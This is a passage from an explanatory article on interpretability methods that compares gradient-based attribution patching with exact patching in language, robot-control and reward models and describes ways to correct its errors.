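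Zhang and Wang reduce these errors with a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes along the way. For x₁² at 3, gradient × input gives 18 instead of 9. The correction is half the second derivative times the squared distance, ½ · 2 · 9 = 9, and subtracting it removes the whole error. On GPT-2's name task, the correction lowered the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps lowered the error to 3%.

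No correction fixed the error on the fact task, which casts some doubt on the task's numbers. The average slope along one component's own path, times the distance, must equal the exact effect. Yet with ten steps along that path, integrated gradients still had an error of 41% on Gemma-2 (2B) and 64% on Pythia. Either the output changes very abruptly within a tenth of the path, or the exact and estimated effects come from different interventions. On Pythia's name task, going from ten steps to about forty didn't reduce the error, which makes the second explanation more likely. Some of the error in the table may therefore not come from curvature.

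They also found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component, not from the component's own activation function, as it would in a saturated unit. The curvature of the whole network's response was between 2 and 66 times as large as the activation function's and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting for the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. A hand-set network with one saturated unit therefore reproduces the simplest way a gradient fails, but probably not the most common one in a language model. Saturation can still cause errors, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that the gradient estimate is unreliable wherever the slope is close to zero.

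### Two robots, two answers

Two trained models can give opposite results even on the same data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the gradient estimate with exact patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, both tuned on the same ten household-style tasks. The researchers altered the instructions, for example by replacing a noun with a synonym or "left" with "right", and patched the attention output of individual layers.

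| Model | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The gradient estimate could almost replace exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but was nearly useless in π0.5. Reversed directions caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers the estimate was close to zero, while exact patching found a strongly negative effect. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251, so they weren't the only problem. The researchers conclude that the estimate's reliability depends on the model and shouldn't be assumed for a new architecture. No test on a hand-set network could have predicted which of the two models would behave linearly.

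A low correlation doesn't always indicate non-linearity, though. *reward-lens* (2026) reports that attribution barely predicts the effects of patching in reward models, which score a language model's answers. Across 64 components, all six rank correlations were 0.3 or lower, and three were negative. In one comparison, the last layers received the most attribution, but patching the first layers had the largest effect.

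Here, attribution means what a component adds directly to the final score, excluding its influence on later components. Direct and total effects can rank components differently even in a linear network, with no curvature or interaction. Suppose an early component outputs a = 1, a later one outputs b = 5a, and the score is a + b = 6. The direct contributions are 1 and 5. Setting the early component to zero removes 6, because b also becomes zero, while setting the later one to zero removes only 5, so the ranking reverses. Each measurement in *reward-lens* also uses a single pair of answers, so the exact correlations could easily change with more data.

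### Measuring the error where it occurs

Neither a hand-set network nor another trained model shows how well the gradient estimate works in a given model, so it has to be checked in that model. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that this takes fewer exact measurements than one might expect, because the errors are far from random. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many of the errors on a single prompt had the same sign, and each component tended to be wrong in the same way across prompts.

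The method measures a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2 (9B), with 256 exact measurements per layer, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. It also helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. Corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in estimates of average effects over many fact prompts.

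This procedure uses exact patching as its ground truth, so a bug in the patching code would cause errors in the corrections. The code can first be tested on a network whose component effects have been calculated by hand.
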